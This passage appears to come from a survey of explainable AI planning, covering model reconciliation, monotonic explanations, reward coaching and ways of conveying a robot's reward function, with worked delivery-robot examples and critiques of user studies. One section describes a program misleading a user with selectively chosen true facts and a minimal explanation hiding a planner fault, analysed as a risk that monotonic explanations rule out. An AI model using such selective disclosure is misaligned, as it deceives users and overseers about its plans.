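Here $V(\pi, M)$ is the expected total reward of plan $\pi$ according to model $M$. Chakraborti and colleagues state the condition using costs instead of rewards, for plans whose actions have deterministic results. Correcting every difference always gives a complete explanation, because the user's model then matches the planner's. That could be a lot to read, so Chakraborti and colleagues look for the complete explanation with the fewest corrections.

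Suppose a visitor thinks that the hall has only 0.1 expected collisions and that a collision costs 10 points, but is right about everything else. This is how the routes look to the visitor before and after each correction:

| Visitor's model | Hall | Offices | Outside path | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | −7 | −15 | −12.5 | Hall |
| Collision penalty corrected to 20 | −8 | −15 | −13 | Hall |
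| Hall's collisions corrected to 0.4 | −10 | −15 | −12.5 | Hall |
| Both corrected | −14 | −15 | −13 | Outside path |

The smallest complete explanation contains both facts. Giving the visitor the whole reward function would not explain the robot's route, because the hall would still look 5 points better to them than the outside path. An explanation based on reward works only if the user already has roughly the right transition model or the explanation supplies it. A reward difference chart supplies it if the chart shows the factors behind each bar.

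A quicker method lists only the differences that concern the actions in the plan. The list would include the collision penalty but not the hall's collision rate, because the robot does not go through the hall, so the hall would still look best to the visitor.

### Agreement that a true fact can break

A caretaker knows the collision rates but thinks that a collision costs 10 points and that the hall takes 9 minutes.

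| Caretaker's model | Hall | Offices | Outside path | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | −13 | −15 | −12.5 | Outside path |
| Hall's time corrected to 6 minutes | −10 | −15 | −12.5 | Hall |
| Collision penalty corrected to 20 | −17 | −15 | −13 | Outside path |
| Both corrected | −14 | −15 | −13 | Outside path |

The caretaker already expects the outside path, so the smallest complete explanation is empty. But the caretaker expects it only because two errors cancel out. If the caretaker later walks through the hall and finds that it takes 6 minutes, the robot's route will look wrong. Telling the caretaker the true collision penalty beforehand prevents this.

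Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no later true correction can invalidate it. Formally, $E$ is monotonic if every set $E'$ with $E \subseteq E' \subseteq D$ is also a complete explanation. The smallest monotonic explanation for the caretaker is the collision penalty alone, while the visitor needs the same two facts as before.

Their example is a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so the robot moves a block by picking it up, tucking its arm, driving and putting the block down. A user who thinks the robot can simply drive off sees no reason to tuck the arm. The smallest complete explanation is that the robot can move only with its arm tucked. If the user later learns that the torso must also be low, the plan looks wrong again, because the user expects a separate step for lowering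 it.

The monotonic explanation that Chakraborti and colleagues give has two facts: the torso must be low before the robot moves, and tucking the arm lowers the torso. It does not include the single fact in the smallest explanation. A program should therefore search for a monotonic explanation separately, rather than add facts to the smallest one.

### Searching for the corrections

The search for the smallest complete explanation starts from the user's model:

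1. Find the best plan in the current model. If the planner's plan is equally good, stop and report the corrections made so far.
2. Otherwise, create a new model for each remaining difference by correcting that difference.
3. Examine the models with the fewest corrections first. Among these, start with corrections that concern an action in the planner's plan or in the plan that the user currently expects.

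The preference in step 3 saves time because a correction that affects neither plan cannot reduce the difference between their scores. Suppose the visitor also thinks that entering a private room loses 3 points, which gives the route through the offices a score of −11. Correcting this doesn't help at first, because neither the hall nor the outside path goes through a private room. But once the visitor knows the true collision penalty and the hall's collision rate, the offices look best. The visitor then also needs to know the true room penalty, so the smallest complete explanation has three facts.

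For a monotonic explanation, the search starts from the planner's model and adds the user's errors to it. It looks for the largest set of errors that the user can keep, in any combination, without another plan looking better. The explanation corrects the rest. If a set of errors makes another plan look better, the search skips every larger set that contains it.

In the caretaker's case, restoring the mistaken 9 minutes leaves the outside path best, but restoring the mistaken 10-point penalty makes the hall best. The search therefore never tries restoring both, even though the outside path would look best if it did. The explanation corrects the penalty, and the caretaker can keep the error about the time.

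Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches on standard planning problems by deleting facts at random from the user's model. The user lacked ten facts in the problems about planetary rovers and in those about stacking blocks. In the rover problems, one or two facts were enough for a complete explanation. In the block problems, the smallest explanations needed two or three facts, and monotonic explanations needed three to five. In problems about transporting goods, the user lacked five facts and needed four or all five.

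The time needed to find the smallest explanation grows quickly with the number of differences. For the block problems, it was between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten. Most of that time goes to finding the best plan in each candidate model. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore tried replacing this step with faster checks, such as whether the planner's plan works in the model and whether each of its actions contributes something. In two of the transport problems, this gave explanations with only three facts. The smallest complete explanation has five, so these were incomplete.

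*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) extends the definitions to MDPs, where the two models can differ in their transition probabilities, rewards, discount factor and starting state. It distinguishes between explaining a policy and explaining behaviour the user has just seen. To explain a policy, the corrections have to make the planner's action look best in every state, including states the robot will hardly ever reach. To explain observed behaviour, they only have to produce a model in which some optimal policy could plausibly have led to it. An explanation of the delivery robot's daytime trip can therefore leave out what it does at night. Observed behaviour sometimes has no such explanation, because something unlikely happened.

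Users may also expect a plan when the planner has found that none exists. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* adapts reconciliation to this case, for systems that combine discrete steps with continuous quantities such as water levels. It identifies the facts that make the goal unreachable using irreducible infeasible sets, which are sets of constraints that cannot all hold together but would no longer conflict if any one were removed.

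### Repairing beliefs about the reward

If the user also acts, their actions give clues about which rewards they know. In *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes use these clues to coach a person working alongside a robot. They assume that the robot knows the true reward function, and that the person plans rationally but may be unaware of some reward components.

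Imagine a human courier who delivers parcels in the same building as the robot. The coaching program would then work as follows:

1. For each subset of the reward components, compute the best policy for someone who knows only those components.
2. Find the subset whose policy best matches what the courier does.
3. Add each missing component in turn and calculate how well the courier would then do under the true reward.
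4. Tell the courier about the component that brings the largest improvement, if this is worth the interruption.

A courier who goes through the offices may know only about time, or about both time and collisions, since the offices are the best route in either case. The program cannot tell which, but it doesn't need to. Telling a courier who knows only about time about collisions would change nothing. Telling them about private rooms would lead them to take the hall, which improves the true total from −15 to −14. A courier who also knows about collisions would switch to the outside path after hearing about private rooms. The program therefore mentions the private rooms. If the courier then takes the hall, the program can infer that they don't know about collisions.

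The number of subsets doubles with each added component, which limits the method to short reward functions. The method can only add missing components, so if the courier imagines a bonus that does not exist, the program cannot remove it. Because it tests one addition at a time, it can also miss a pair of corrections that only help together, like the two that the visitor needs.

Tabrez and colleagues tested their program with 26 participants, who played a colour version of Sudoku with a robot arm. The robot warned participants when they were about to place a block that would make the puzzle unsolvable, and for some it also named the rule that the move would eventually break. Of the 10 people who received only warnings, 8 failed the game, compared with 2 of the 10 who also received reasons. The researchers had not predicted this difference, but chance would rarely produce one so large (Fisher's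 exact test gives p ≈ 0.02). Several people who ignored the plain warnings wrote that they did not trust a warning without a reason.

However, the participants had learned the rules beforehand and practised them on test puzzles. From the reason, they learned that a move that looked fine would break one of these rules several moves later. They did not learn a missing part of the reward function. The study is therefore better evidence that people need help looking ahead, and distrust unexplained warnings, than that the program can correct their beliefs about the reward.

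Assuming that every mistake comes from the reward can also lead to the wrong correction. Suppose a courier knows that the penalty for a collision is 20 points but thinks that the hall has 0.1 expected collisions, so they take the hall. A program that assumes the courier has the right collision rates will infer that they put the penalty at less than 17.1 points. It will show them that the penalty is 20 points, which they already knew, and they will keep using the hall.

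*One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation* (2021) makes the same assumption. Its method changes a person's reward function for chosen regions of the state space, using sentences such as "The center hallway is on fire". This is a fact about the world, but the method treats it as a change in the reward for being in the hallway. That may be enough to get someone to take another route today. But a user who treats the crowd in the delivery robot's hall as a fixed penalty for using it will wrongly expect the robot to avoid the hall at night.

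### When the planner does not know the user's model

Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the planner has the user's model, though they acknowledge that in practice a program would have to learn it. If the learned model is wrong, the explanation can fail. For example, if a program uses the caretaker's model for the visitor, its explanation will include only the 20-point penalty for a collision, and the visitor will still expect the route through the hall. Asking users which route they expected narrows down what they might believe, but many combinations of beliefs lead to the same route.

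Sreedharan and colleagues avoid the user's model altogether in their 2019 paper and learn how explanations affect people's reactions. They show people a robot's moves together with a random selection of messages about its model, and ask whether each move makes sense. From the answers, they train a classifier $\hat{L}$ that predicts whether a move will make sense (1) or not (0) to someone who has read a given set of messages $m$. For a sequence of moves $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n$, the program then chooses the messages that minimise

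$$C(m) + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 - \hat{L}(\tau_i, m)\big)$$

where $C(m)$ is the cost of communicating the messages and $\alpha$ sets how much each puzzling move counts.

The researchers tested this on 45 people on Mechanical Turk, who watched a warehouse robot with a fragile box detour to an inspection station. They excluded seven people who found nothing puzzling even without an explanation. A decision tree trained on the other 38 people's answers had an average cross-validation score of 0.935. A classifier can get much of such a score from ordinary moves that puzzle nobody, so this figure does not show how well the tree predicts the effect of the messages.

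The classifier made a shorter explanation possible. Formally, users needed to know both that the box was fragile and that the robot must take fragile boxes to the station. The classifier predicted that the rule alone would be enough, because people could infer that the box was fragile. The approach requires earlier users with similar knowledge, and Sreedharan and colleagues suggest learning a separate classifier for each type of user.

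Language models can also be used to guess what the user believes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that an assistive robot already has a model of the user's beliefs, because describing everything one believes would be too much trouble. Instead, a language model uses the user's question and the robot's own records, such as its database of objects, to predict where the user's beliefs differ from the robot's. The explanation doesn't have to be about whether a plan is optimal. If someone asks why the robot hasn't fetched the cup from the table, the answer may be that the robot's database has no cup there. But the prediction can be wrong, and unlike the search through models, this method doesn't prove that the corrections are enough.

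The user may also have no belief about some fact, in which case there is no false value to replace. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) treats explanation as a change in what an agent knows and tries to connect contrastive explanations and model reconciliation in a single logic. It notes that the field still lacks a general theory of explanation for such settings.

For a small model, the simplest solution is to tell everyone a little more than they need. For the delivery robot, three facts would be a complete explanation for both the visitor and the caretaker: a collision deducts 20 points, the hall has 0.4 expected collisions, and the hall takes 6 minutes. Each reader would already know one of these facts.

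### Spreading the explanation over the plan

A long explanation is easier to take in if the user hears each part when it becomes relevant. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that divides the corrections into parts and gives them while the robot carries out its plan. The order matters. In the caretaker's case, someone who hears that the hall takes 6 minutes, and only later that the penalty for a collision is 20 points, will think in the meantime that the robot has made a mistake.

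They propose three versions, which differ in how much of the plan the user must be able to follow at each point:

- **All steps so far.** The plan that the user expects must match the robot's plan from the beginning up to the present step. To make sure that later corrections do not undo this match, the search works backwards from the planner's model, as it does for monotonic explanations.
- **The next step only.** This suits users who are too busy to think back over earlier steps.
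- **Any equally good plan.** The user may see several plans as equally good, and only one of them has to begin like the robot's. To check this, the program plans twice in the user's model, once freely and once with the robot's first steps as a constraint. If both plans cost the same, no correction is necessary yet.

The researchers compared these versions with two others, one that gave the smallest complete explanation at the start and one that split it at random. They recruited 150 people on Mechanical Turk to supervise a simulated Mars rover while also solving puzzles. The introduction left out several facts, such as the rover's need to calibrate its camera before taking a picture. Participants judged whether each of the rover's 30 actions was questionable. Two of the actions were random ones the researchers had inserted.

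| Explanation | Valid responses | Actions questioned (mean) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 19 | 7.3 | 0.80 |
| Split at random | 19 | 8.8 | 0.75 |
| All steps so far | 20 | 5.3 | 0.86 |
| Next step only | 18 | 5.3 | 0.85 |
| Any equally good plan | 18 | 4.9 | 0.87 |

People who received the explanation in well-timed parts questioned fewer actions and reported a lower workload than those in the other two groups. Splitting the explanation at random was worse than giving it all at once, so the benefit came from the timing rather than the smaller portions. The version that allowed any equally good plan also needed three corrections instead of five.

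The accuracy figures are a poor measure of understanding. Someone who questioned nothing would have been right about 28 of the 30 actions, an accuracy of 0.93, higher than any group's. The researchers excluded 56 people for failing to identify the inserted actions, but among the rest, differences in accuracy mostly reflect how often people objected to correct actions. The study therefore shows that well-timed explanations reduce unnecessary objections, but not whether they help people recognise a bad action.

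### Changing the plan instead

A planner can also avoid the need for an explanation by choosing a plan the user expects, which the literature calls an explicable plan. If the robot took the hall, the visitor would need no corrections, and the robot would score only 1 point less than on the outside path. A planner can weigh the two options if the designer sets a penalty for each correction. At 0.3 points each, the visitor's two corrections subtract 0.6 points, which is less than the 1 point lost by taking the hall, so the robot should take the outside path and explain. At more than half a point each, it should take the hall.

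This calculation leaves out who bears the loss. The extra collisions in the hall mostly harm people who gain nothing when the visitor is spared an explanation. The visitor also goes on believing that the hall is almost free of collisions.

The loss can be much larger than in the robot's case. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation - An Empirical Study*, measured it for a simulated search-and-rescue robot inside a damaged building, whose human commander outside has an old map:

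| Robot's plan | Corrections to the map (average) | Cost of the plan (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Best on the commander's map | 0 | 16 |

Following the commander's map almost tripled the cost of the plan, and only saved the robot from explaining two or three changes to the map. When an explanation is this short, a robot should usually give it. Changing the plan makes more sense when the user has no time to listen or when the plan the user expects is almost as good.

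### How people give and use corrections

The same paper reports two studies of whether people explain plans by correcting each other's models and whether they can use such corrections. In the first, participants played the robot. They saw the true map, a route and the commander's outdated map, and marked the corrections that would convince the commander that the route was correct and the best available. Each participant explained 12 routes.

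Twelve participants received only these instructions, and most of their explanations corrected every difference between the maps. Ten others also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced smallest complete explanations. People therefore seem to give short explanations when they need to limit communication, rather than preferring them in general. However, the maps had few differences, and participants had no time limit.

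Participants generally agreed that the corrections were necessary, but were less sure that they were sufficient. Many added written comments, and some of these compared the cost of the route with that of an alternative, which is what a reward difference chart would show.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander. For each of 12 maps, they saw the robot's route and had to decide whether it was the best possible or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. They could also skip a map. The explanation was either a full list of differences, the smallest complete explanation, or a list of only the differences that concerned the robot's route.

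Most people who asked for an explanation then answered correctly, and most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand. But whenever someone received a complete explanation, the correct answer was that the route was the best, so someone who trusted the robot would have scored as well as someone who checked the route. The lists that covered only the robot's route are a better test, because on some maps they did not prove that the route was the best. Participants mostly answered correctly there too, which suggests that they were reading the corrections.

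The published numbers call for some caution because 27 people with 12 maps each should give 324 cases, but the paper's counts add up to 447. The corrections were also all about blocked or open passages on a map, where people can see the alternative routes and compare their lengths by eye. The study did not test whether people can use a corrected collision penalty or probability in the same way.

### Users who do not reason perfectly

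Model reconciliation assumes that users will find the best plan once they have the right facts. The second study offers some evidence against this. Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the robot's route was the best one on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to the effort of working out the best route and partly to the scoring, which made people cautious. The scoring may well account for much of it. Because a right answer scored 70 points more than a wrong one, an explanation was worth its 5-point deduction if it raised the chance of answering correctly by just over 7 percentage points.

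The Sudoku players are clearer evidence that people can do less than the method assumes, because they knew the rules but did not see where a move would lead. The warehouse study shows that people can also do more, since its participants could infer that the box was fragile. A formally complete explanation may therefore be too short for one user and too long for another.

Chakraborti and colleagues suggest allowing for users' limited reasoning by assuming that they might also expect plans that are close to the best. In the delivery robot example, the visitor has to compare −14 with −13 after both corrections, and a small arithmetic error would reverse the result. If the visitor can only tell plans apart when they differ by at least 2 points, no set of true facts about the model will make the outside path look clearly better than the hall. The program should then also print the totals and a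 note that the decision was close.

### Making a plan acceptable with selected truths

Chakraborti and colleagues require every correction to agree with the planner's model. They point out that the planner could otherwise generate explanations that contradict that model. The method for unknown user models chooses messages that make the robot's moves seem reasonable, but, as Sreedharan and colleagues note, it does not require those messages to be true.

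A program can mislead a user with true statements by choosing which ones to make. Suppose the operator of the delivery robot wants the caretaker to approve of the hall, although the planner's model rates it worse than the outside path. The program need only tell the caretaker, truthfully, that the hall takes 6 minutes. The caretaker, who still thinks the penalty for a collision is 10 points, will then rate the hall at −10 and the outside path at −12.5, and so prefer the worse route.

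Requiring explanations to be monotonic rules this out. A monotonic explanation must still hold after the user learns every other fact in the planner's model. Given all those facts, the outside path is best, so the hall has no monotonic explanation. More generally, a plan has a monotonic explanation only if it is optimal in the planner's model.

The smallest explanation can also hide a fault in the planner. For example, the mistyped collision penalty of 2 sends the robot through the crowded hall. A safety officer rightly believes the penalty should be 20, but thinks the hall takes 8 minutes and has 0.3 expected collisions. The officer therefore rates the hall at −14 and the outside path at −13, and asks why the robot did not go outside.

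Either of two corrections makes the hall look best. If the program reports that the hall takes 6 minutes, the officer rates it at −12 and accepts the route without hearing about the collision penalty. If the program reports that the penalty for a collision is 2 points, the officer can see at once that something is wrong. Each explanation contains a single fact, so a search for the smallest one might return either. Only the explanation about the penalty is monotonic, because an officer who accepted the hall after hearing its time would reject it again on learning that it has 0.4 expected collisions. When explanations are the same length, the program should therefore choose a monotonic one.

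In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues argue that people would be more guarded with social media platforms if they realised the platforms were profiling them. A program that selects its explanations to suit the user should therefore disclose this and offer the full list of differences on request. The safety officer's list would have three entries, including the mistyped penalty.

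## Conveying the whole reward function

Explaining one trip requires only the facts that make that trip look sensible. But someone who will work beside the delivery robot for months also has to anticipate trips that nobody has explained. To do that, they need to know the robot's objective, in which one collision counts as much as 20 minutes of travel and one private room counts as much as 5 minutes.

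*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) considers rewards that are weighted sums of features, which are quantities the reward function counts, such as minutes or collisions. It divides existing methods into those that tell the person the weights and those that let the person infer them from what the robot does.

| Family | Form | Example for the delivery robot |
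|---|---|---|
| Features and weights | Full list | 1 point per minute, 20 per collision, 5 per private room |
| Features and weights | Subset | Only the two largest weights, 20 and 5 |
| Features and weights | Broader concepts | One weight for "disturbing people", covering collisions and private rooms |
| Behaviour | Best and worst trajectories | At midday, the outside path and the offices |
| Behaviour | Summary of important states | Recordings of the departures where a wrong choice would lose most |
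| Behaviour | Component values | Bar charts for a few chosen decisions |

### Stating the weights

Listing every feature and its weight conveys the whole reward function, but Sanneman and Shah expect three difficulties. There may be too many features to consider at once, the features may mean nothing to a person (as is common when a neural network has learned them), and the person may be unable to work out the best plan from the weights.

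Giving only some of the weights makes the explanation shorter, but a weight's size is a poor guide to whether it can be left out. Suppose a new employee is told only that the robot loses 20 points for a collision and 5 for a private room. At midday, they rate the hall at −8, the offices at −10 and the outside path at −1, and correctly predict the outside path. At night, they rate both the hall and the outside path at −1, so they cannot tell which one the robot will take. The omitted weight is the smallest, but it applies to every minute of every trip.

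Grouping features can also lead to wrong predictions. If the designer merges collisions and private rooms into "disturbing people" and gives their average weight, 12.5, the midday totals become −11 for the hall, −30 for the offices and −12.6 for the outside path. The employee then wrongly expects the planner to choose the hall, which has the highest total. Grouping is safer when the merged features have similar weights.

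### Showing what the robot does

A person who sees the robot's route and knows which other routes it could have taken can infer something about the weights. If the employee knows every weight except the collision penalty, they can infer from the midday trip along the outside path that the penalty is between 17.1 and 60. If they also learn that the offices are the worst of the three routes, they know that the hall is better than the offices, so the penalty must be below 22.5. Knowing both the best and worst routes therefore narrows the range to between 17.1 and 22.5. However, a person can only learn the weights relative to each other from the robot's behaviour, because doubling all of them would not change any route.

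When there are too many situations to show, a summary presents the robot's behaviour in a few of them. Sanneman and Shah adopt a definition from Amir and Amir (2018), in which the most important states are those with the largest gap between the best and the worst action value. A mistake would be most serious in these states, but they are not always the most informative for the viewer. The gap between the delivery robot's best and worst routes is 2 points at midday and 8 at night, because at night the nearly empty hall totals −7 and the offices still total −15. A summary with room for one trip would therefore show the night trip through the hall. The hall is the best route at night for any collision penalty below 180, so the viewer would learn very little about the penalty.

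### Choosing examples for a viewer who infers the reward

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, choose examples of the robot's behaviour by how much users can learn from them. They argue that users don't need to be able to write down the reward function as long as they have a feel for its trade-offs. Robots usually use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from behaviour, to learn what people want. Here, the person infers the robot's reward function instead.

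The viewer starts with a probability for each candidate set of weights $\theta$ and updates it after seeing the trajectories $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$:

$$P(\theta \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$$

The program then looks for the situations in which the robot's best behaviour gives the true weights $\theta^*$ the highest probability. At each step it adds the example that raises this probability most, and it stops when no further example helps or when it has ten examples.

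In the exact version of this model, $P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$ is 1 if the trajectory is optimal for $\theta$ and 0 otherwise, so each example eliminates every candidate that would have led to different behaviour. Suppose the employee thinks that the collision penalty is equally likely to be 5, 10, 20, 30, 50 or 70, and knows the other weights and the collision rates:

| Trip shown | Expected collisions in the hall | Robot's route | Penalties that remain | Probability of 20 |
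|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.05 | Hall | All six | 1/6 |
| Busy midday | 0.4 | Outside path | 20, 30, 50 | 1/3 |
| Quieter midday | 0.3 | Hall | 5, 10, 20 | 1/3 |
| Both midday trips | | | 20 | 1 |

The two midday trips are enough for a viewer who can compare totals exactly. But with a penalty of 30, the hall would total −15 on the quieter day and the outside path −13.5, a difference of only 1.5 points. A viewer who cannot distinguish totals less than 2 points apart would not rule out 30 after seeing the robot take the hall. The busy midday trip would not rule it out either, so this viewer needs another example.

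Huang and colleagues therefore tried approximate models of the viewer. Some eliminate a candidate only if its best trajectory is further than a threshold $\tau$ from the one the viewer saw. Others lower a candidate's probability by the factor $e^{-\lambda d}$, where $d$ is the distance between the two trajectories, but never eliminate it. They measured distance in three ways: the difference in total reward, how far apart the trajectories are in space, and whether they follow the same broad strategy, such as merging in front of another car or behind it. This gave five distinct models, because the two kinds of update are equivalent under the third measure.

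### The driving study

The study compared the models by teaching people the driving style of a simulated car on a three-lane motorway with one other vehicle. The program could choose examples from 21,216 situations. For each of six new situations, participants then picked which of four trajectories best matched the car's style. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7, which counted for a correct answer and against a wrong one. After exclusions, 161 participants remained.

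The exact model chose only one example, because every other candidate set of weights would have produced slightly different driving in that situation, and an exact viewer could rule them all out from one trajectory. People could not detect such small differences. The best approximate model, which eliminated candidates according to distance in space, taught them significantly better (p = 0.025). The other approximations were mostly little better than the exact model. Huang and colleagues chose the best of five models and tested it on the same data, so its real advantage is probably smaller than the result suggests.

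They also compared it with letting people watch the car in eight random situations. The chosen examples did somewhat better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Whether the examples covered the car's different strategies mattered more. People who had seen the car merge in front of another vehicle, but never behind one, tended to think it always merged in front. On tests where it merged behind, they did worse than people who had seen neither kind of merge. The number of examples made almost no difference.

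Huang and colleagues then added examples to cover the missing strategies and recruited 63 more people, of whom 53 remained after exclusions. With these additions, the examples chosen by the best model outperformed the random examples (p = 0.049), but random examples with full coverage were not significantly better than the random examples alone (p = 0.159). The first result would not be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so the study gives only weak evidence that choosing examples by a model of the viewer is better than letting people watch. It gives a better reason to avoid one-sided examples, so someone who has to anticipate the delivery robot should see it take both the hall and the outside path.

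### Examples that contradict the learner's expectations

How much a viewer learns from a trajectory also depends on which alternatives they compare it with. In standard IRL, as in a reward difference chart, each alternative changes one action and then returns to the optimal policy. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) proposes that people instead imagine what the robot would do if it had the objective they currently think it has.

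In their example, a delivery robot takes two extra steps to avoid mud. The viewer learns that mud is at least as bad as two steps, but not how much worse it might be. They may then expect a four-step detour on another map. If the robot drives straight through the mud there, the viewer learns an upper limit on how bad mud is. Standard IRL doesn't consider the full detour, so it can misjudge how useful this second example is.

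Their program chooses each example as follows:

1. Represent the learner's belief as the set of all weights that fit the examples so far.
2. Draw a sample of weights from this set. For each one, compute the trajectory that the learner would expect in every possible situation.
3. Find the situation in which the robot's real trajectory would rule out the largest part of the set.
4. Show that example, update the set and repeat until no example rules out anything more.

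Suppose the employee has seen the delivery robot's busy midday trip and thinks the collision penalty could be anything from 17.1 to 60. On the quieter day, a penalty above 24 would make the robot take the outside path, so seeing it take the hall rules out more than four fifths of that range. Another trip at the busy time would not narrow the range at all.

The same calculation predicts how hard a test question will be. If the employee has seen only the busy midday trip, less than a fifth of the penalties they consider possible lead to the right answer for the quieter day, so they will probably get it wrong. In a study by Lee and colleagues, participants gave the optimal answer to 86% of the questions predicted to be easy, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones.

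The study had 216 participants, and the researchers excluded four. Participants learned three small tasks, each from five to seven demonstrations, and then drew the robot's best path in six new situations per task. They knew which features counted and had to infer only the weights. The researchers compared their method with an earlier one that used one-action changes. They also tested whether it helped to introduce the features gradually, starting with examples that involved only some of them.

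| Choice of demonstrations | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-action changes | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| One-action changes, features introduced gradually | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Learner's expectations | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Learner's expectations, features introduced gradually | 91% | 45% | 68% |

Overall, the new method made no significant difference. Across its two versions, it raised performance on hard questions from 37% to 44% but lowered it on easy ones from 90% to 83%, and it required more mental effort. The drop on easy questions came entirely from the version that did not introduce features gradually. All four sets of demonstrations ultimately narrowed the possible weights to the same range, so a perfect learner would have done equally well with any of them. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first examples may have differed too much from what people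 expected. A teacher who wants to use surprising examples should therefore start with simple ones.

### Viewers who generalise in another way

So far, the viewer has always tried to infer the reward. Some people may instead expect the robot to do what it did in a similar situation, which machine learning researchers call imitation learning. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz et al., 2019) developed summaries for such viewers. In simulations, viewers reconstructed the policy less accurately when the summary assumed a way of generalising other than their own. A study with people found that participants generalised differently in different contexts, and that matching the summary to how they generalised could improve their performance.

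For example, snow might block the outside path at midday. Someone who has inferred the weights can work out that the hall, at −14, is better than the offices, at −15, but someone who only remembers that the robot goes outside at midday has no basis for predicting which one it will take. A summary for the second person should include a trip with the path blocked, which the first would not need.

The designer may not know which kind of viewer they have. The motorway study suggests a mixture, because its participants did badly on strategies they had not seen even when the examples determined the weights. Huang and colleagues suggest that people might first decide which strategy the car will follow and then work out the details. Their model and Lee and colleagues' model both assume that the viewer knows the relevant features. An employee who thinks the robot avoids noise rather than collisions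 could watch many trips without noticing the mistake, because crowded halls are usually noisy. Naming the features before showing the trips would prevent this.

### Four measures of understanding

To compare such different explanations, researchers need to measure what people have learned about the reward. Sanneman and Shah propose four tests:

| Test | What the person does | Score |
|---|---|---|
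| Free description | Describes in their own words how the robot decides | Overlap with the true features and their order of importance |
| Choosing features and weights | Picks the relevant features from a list that includes irrelevant ones, and weights them | The same overlap |
| Choosing between trajectories | Picks the best of several trajectories | Share of correct choices |
| Producing the best trajectory | Shows what they think the robot should do | One minus the normalised regret |

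The overlap in the first two tests is the number of items in both the person's answer and the truth, divided by the number of items in either. The delivery robot has three features and three pairwise rankings (collisions above rooms, collisions above minutes, rooms above minutes). An employee who mentions only minutes and collisions, and ranks collisions higher, gives three of the six items and scores 0.5.

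This score depends on the order of the weights but not their size. Someone who thinks the penalty for a collision is 10 points still ranks the features correctly and gets full marks, but wrongly expects the robot to take the hall at midday. The last two tests can reveal this error.

Regret is the reward that the person's trajectory $\xi^H$ loses compared with the optimal trajectory $\xi^*$. The 2021 paper divides it by the optimal reward:

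$$1 - \frac{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi^H)}{R(\xi^*)}$$

This formula fails if the optimal reward is negative. If the outside path earns −13 and the hall −14, an employee who chooses the hall scores 1 + 1/13 = 1.08, more than the 1 for the right answer. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) instead divides by the difference in reward between the best and worst possible trajectories. The hall then scores 0.5 and the offices 0. But if the robot could also wander until it had lost 113 points, the hall would score 0.99. Scores are therefore comparable only between people who faced the same situation.

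Sanneman's doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), reports an experiment that tested the four measures together. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together, found two components. One reflects how well people know the features and weights, and the other how well they know the behaviour that follows from them. A study that uses only one kind of test can therefore miss whether an explanation improves the other kind of knowledge.

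### When a full list helps and when grouping does better

In 2021, Sanneman and Shah expected descriptions of features and weights to work best for simple reward functions and demonstrations of behaviour to work best for complex ones. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), they tested a broad range of explanations on people, using reward functions with different numbers of features. With more features, people had a higher workload and understood the reward function less well. Yet giving them the reward function directly was effective for both simple and complex reward functions, so demonstrations did not become the better choice as the number of features grew.

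Explanations that gave all or nearly all of the reward information, including the full list, were associated with a higher workload. Grouping features into broader concepts supported understanding better than any other method except the full list. When reward functions were complex, grouping was also associated with a lower workload and more favourable ratings. An engineer who can study the reward function at a desk should therefore get the full list. Grouping is better for someone who has many features to take in and other work to do. Sanneman adds, based on the wider series of experiments in her thesis, that the groups have to suit the task and the user.

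The information bottleneck, a method from information theory, offers a way of finding such groups automatically. It sorts the inputs $X$ of the reward function into groups $Z$ so as to maximise

$$I(Y; Z) - \beta\, I(X; Z)$$

Here $I(Y; Z)$ is how much information, in bits, the groups give about the reward $Y$, and $I(X; Z)$ is how much detail they retain about the inputs, which Sanneman and colleagues call complexity. A larger $\beta$ produces fewer, coarser groups. The researchers measure what the grouping loses as distortion, which is the average squared error of someone who predicts the reward from the group alone.

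Suppose the delivery robot's building also has consulting rooms, which cost 10 points to enter, and storerooms, which cost 3, and that the three kinds of room are equally common:

| Groups and their average penalties | Complexity (bits) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| All rooms (6) | 0 | 8.67 |
| Consulting rooms (10); offices and storerooms (4) | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Offices (5); consulting rooms and storerooms (6.5) | 0.92 | 8.17 |
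| Each kind separately (10, 5, 3) | 1.58 | 0 |

The two middle rows are equally complex, but the first is far more accurate. Sanneman and colleagues used this kind of contrast to separate the effects of complexity and distortion. They gave people groupings designed for the true reward and others designed for something irrelevant, such as a square's column on a grid.

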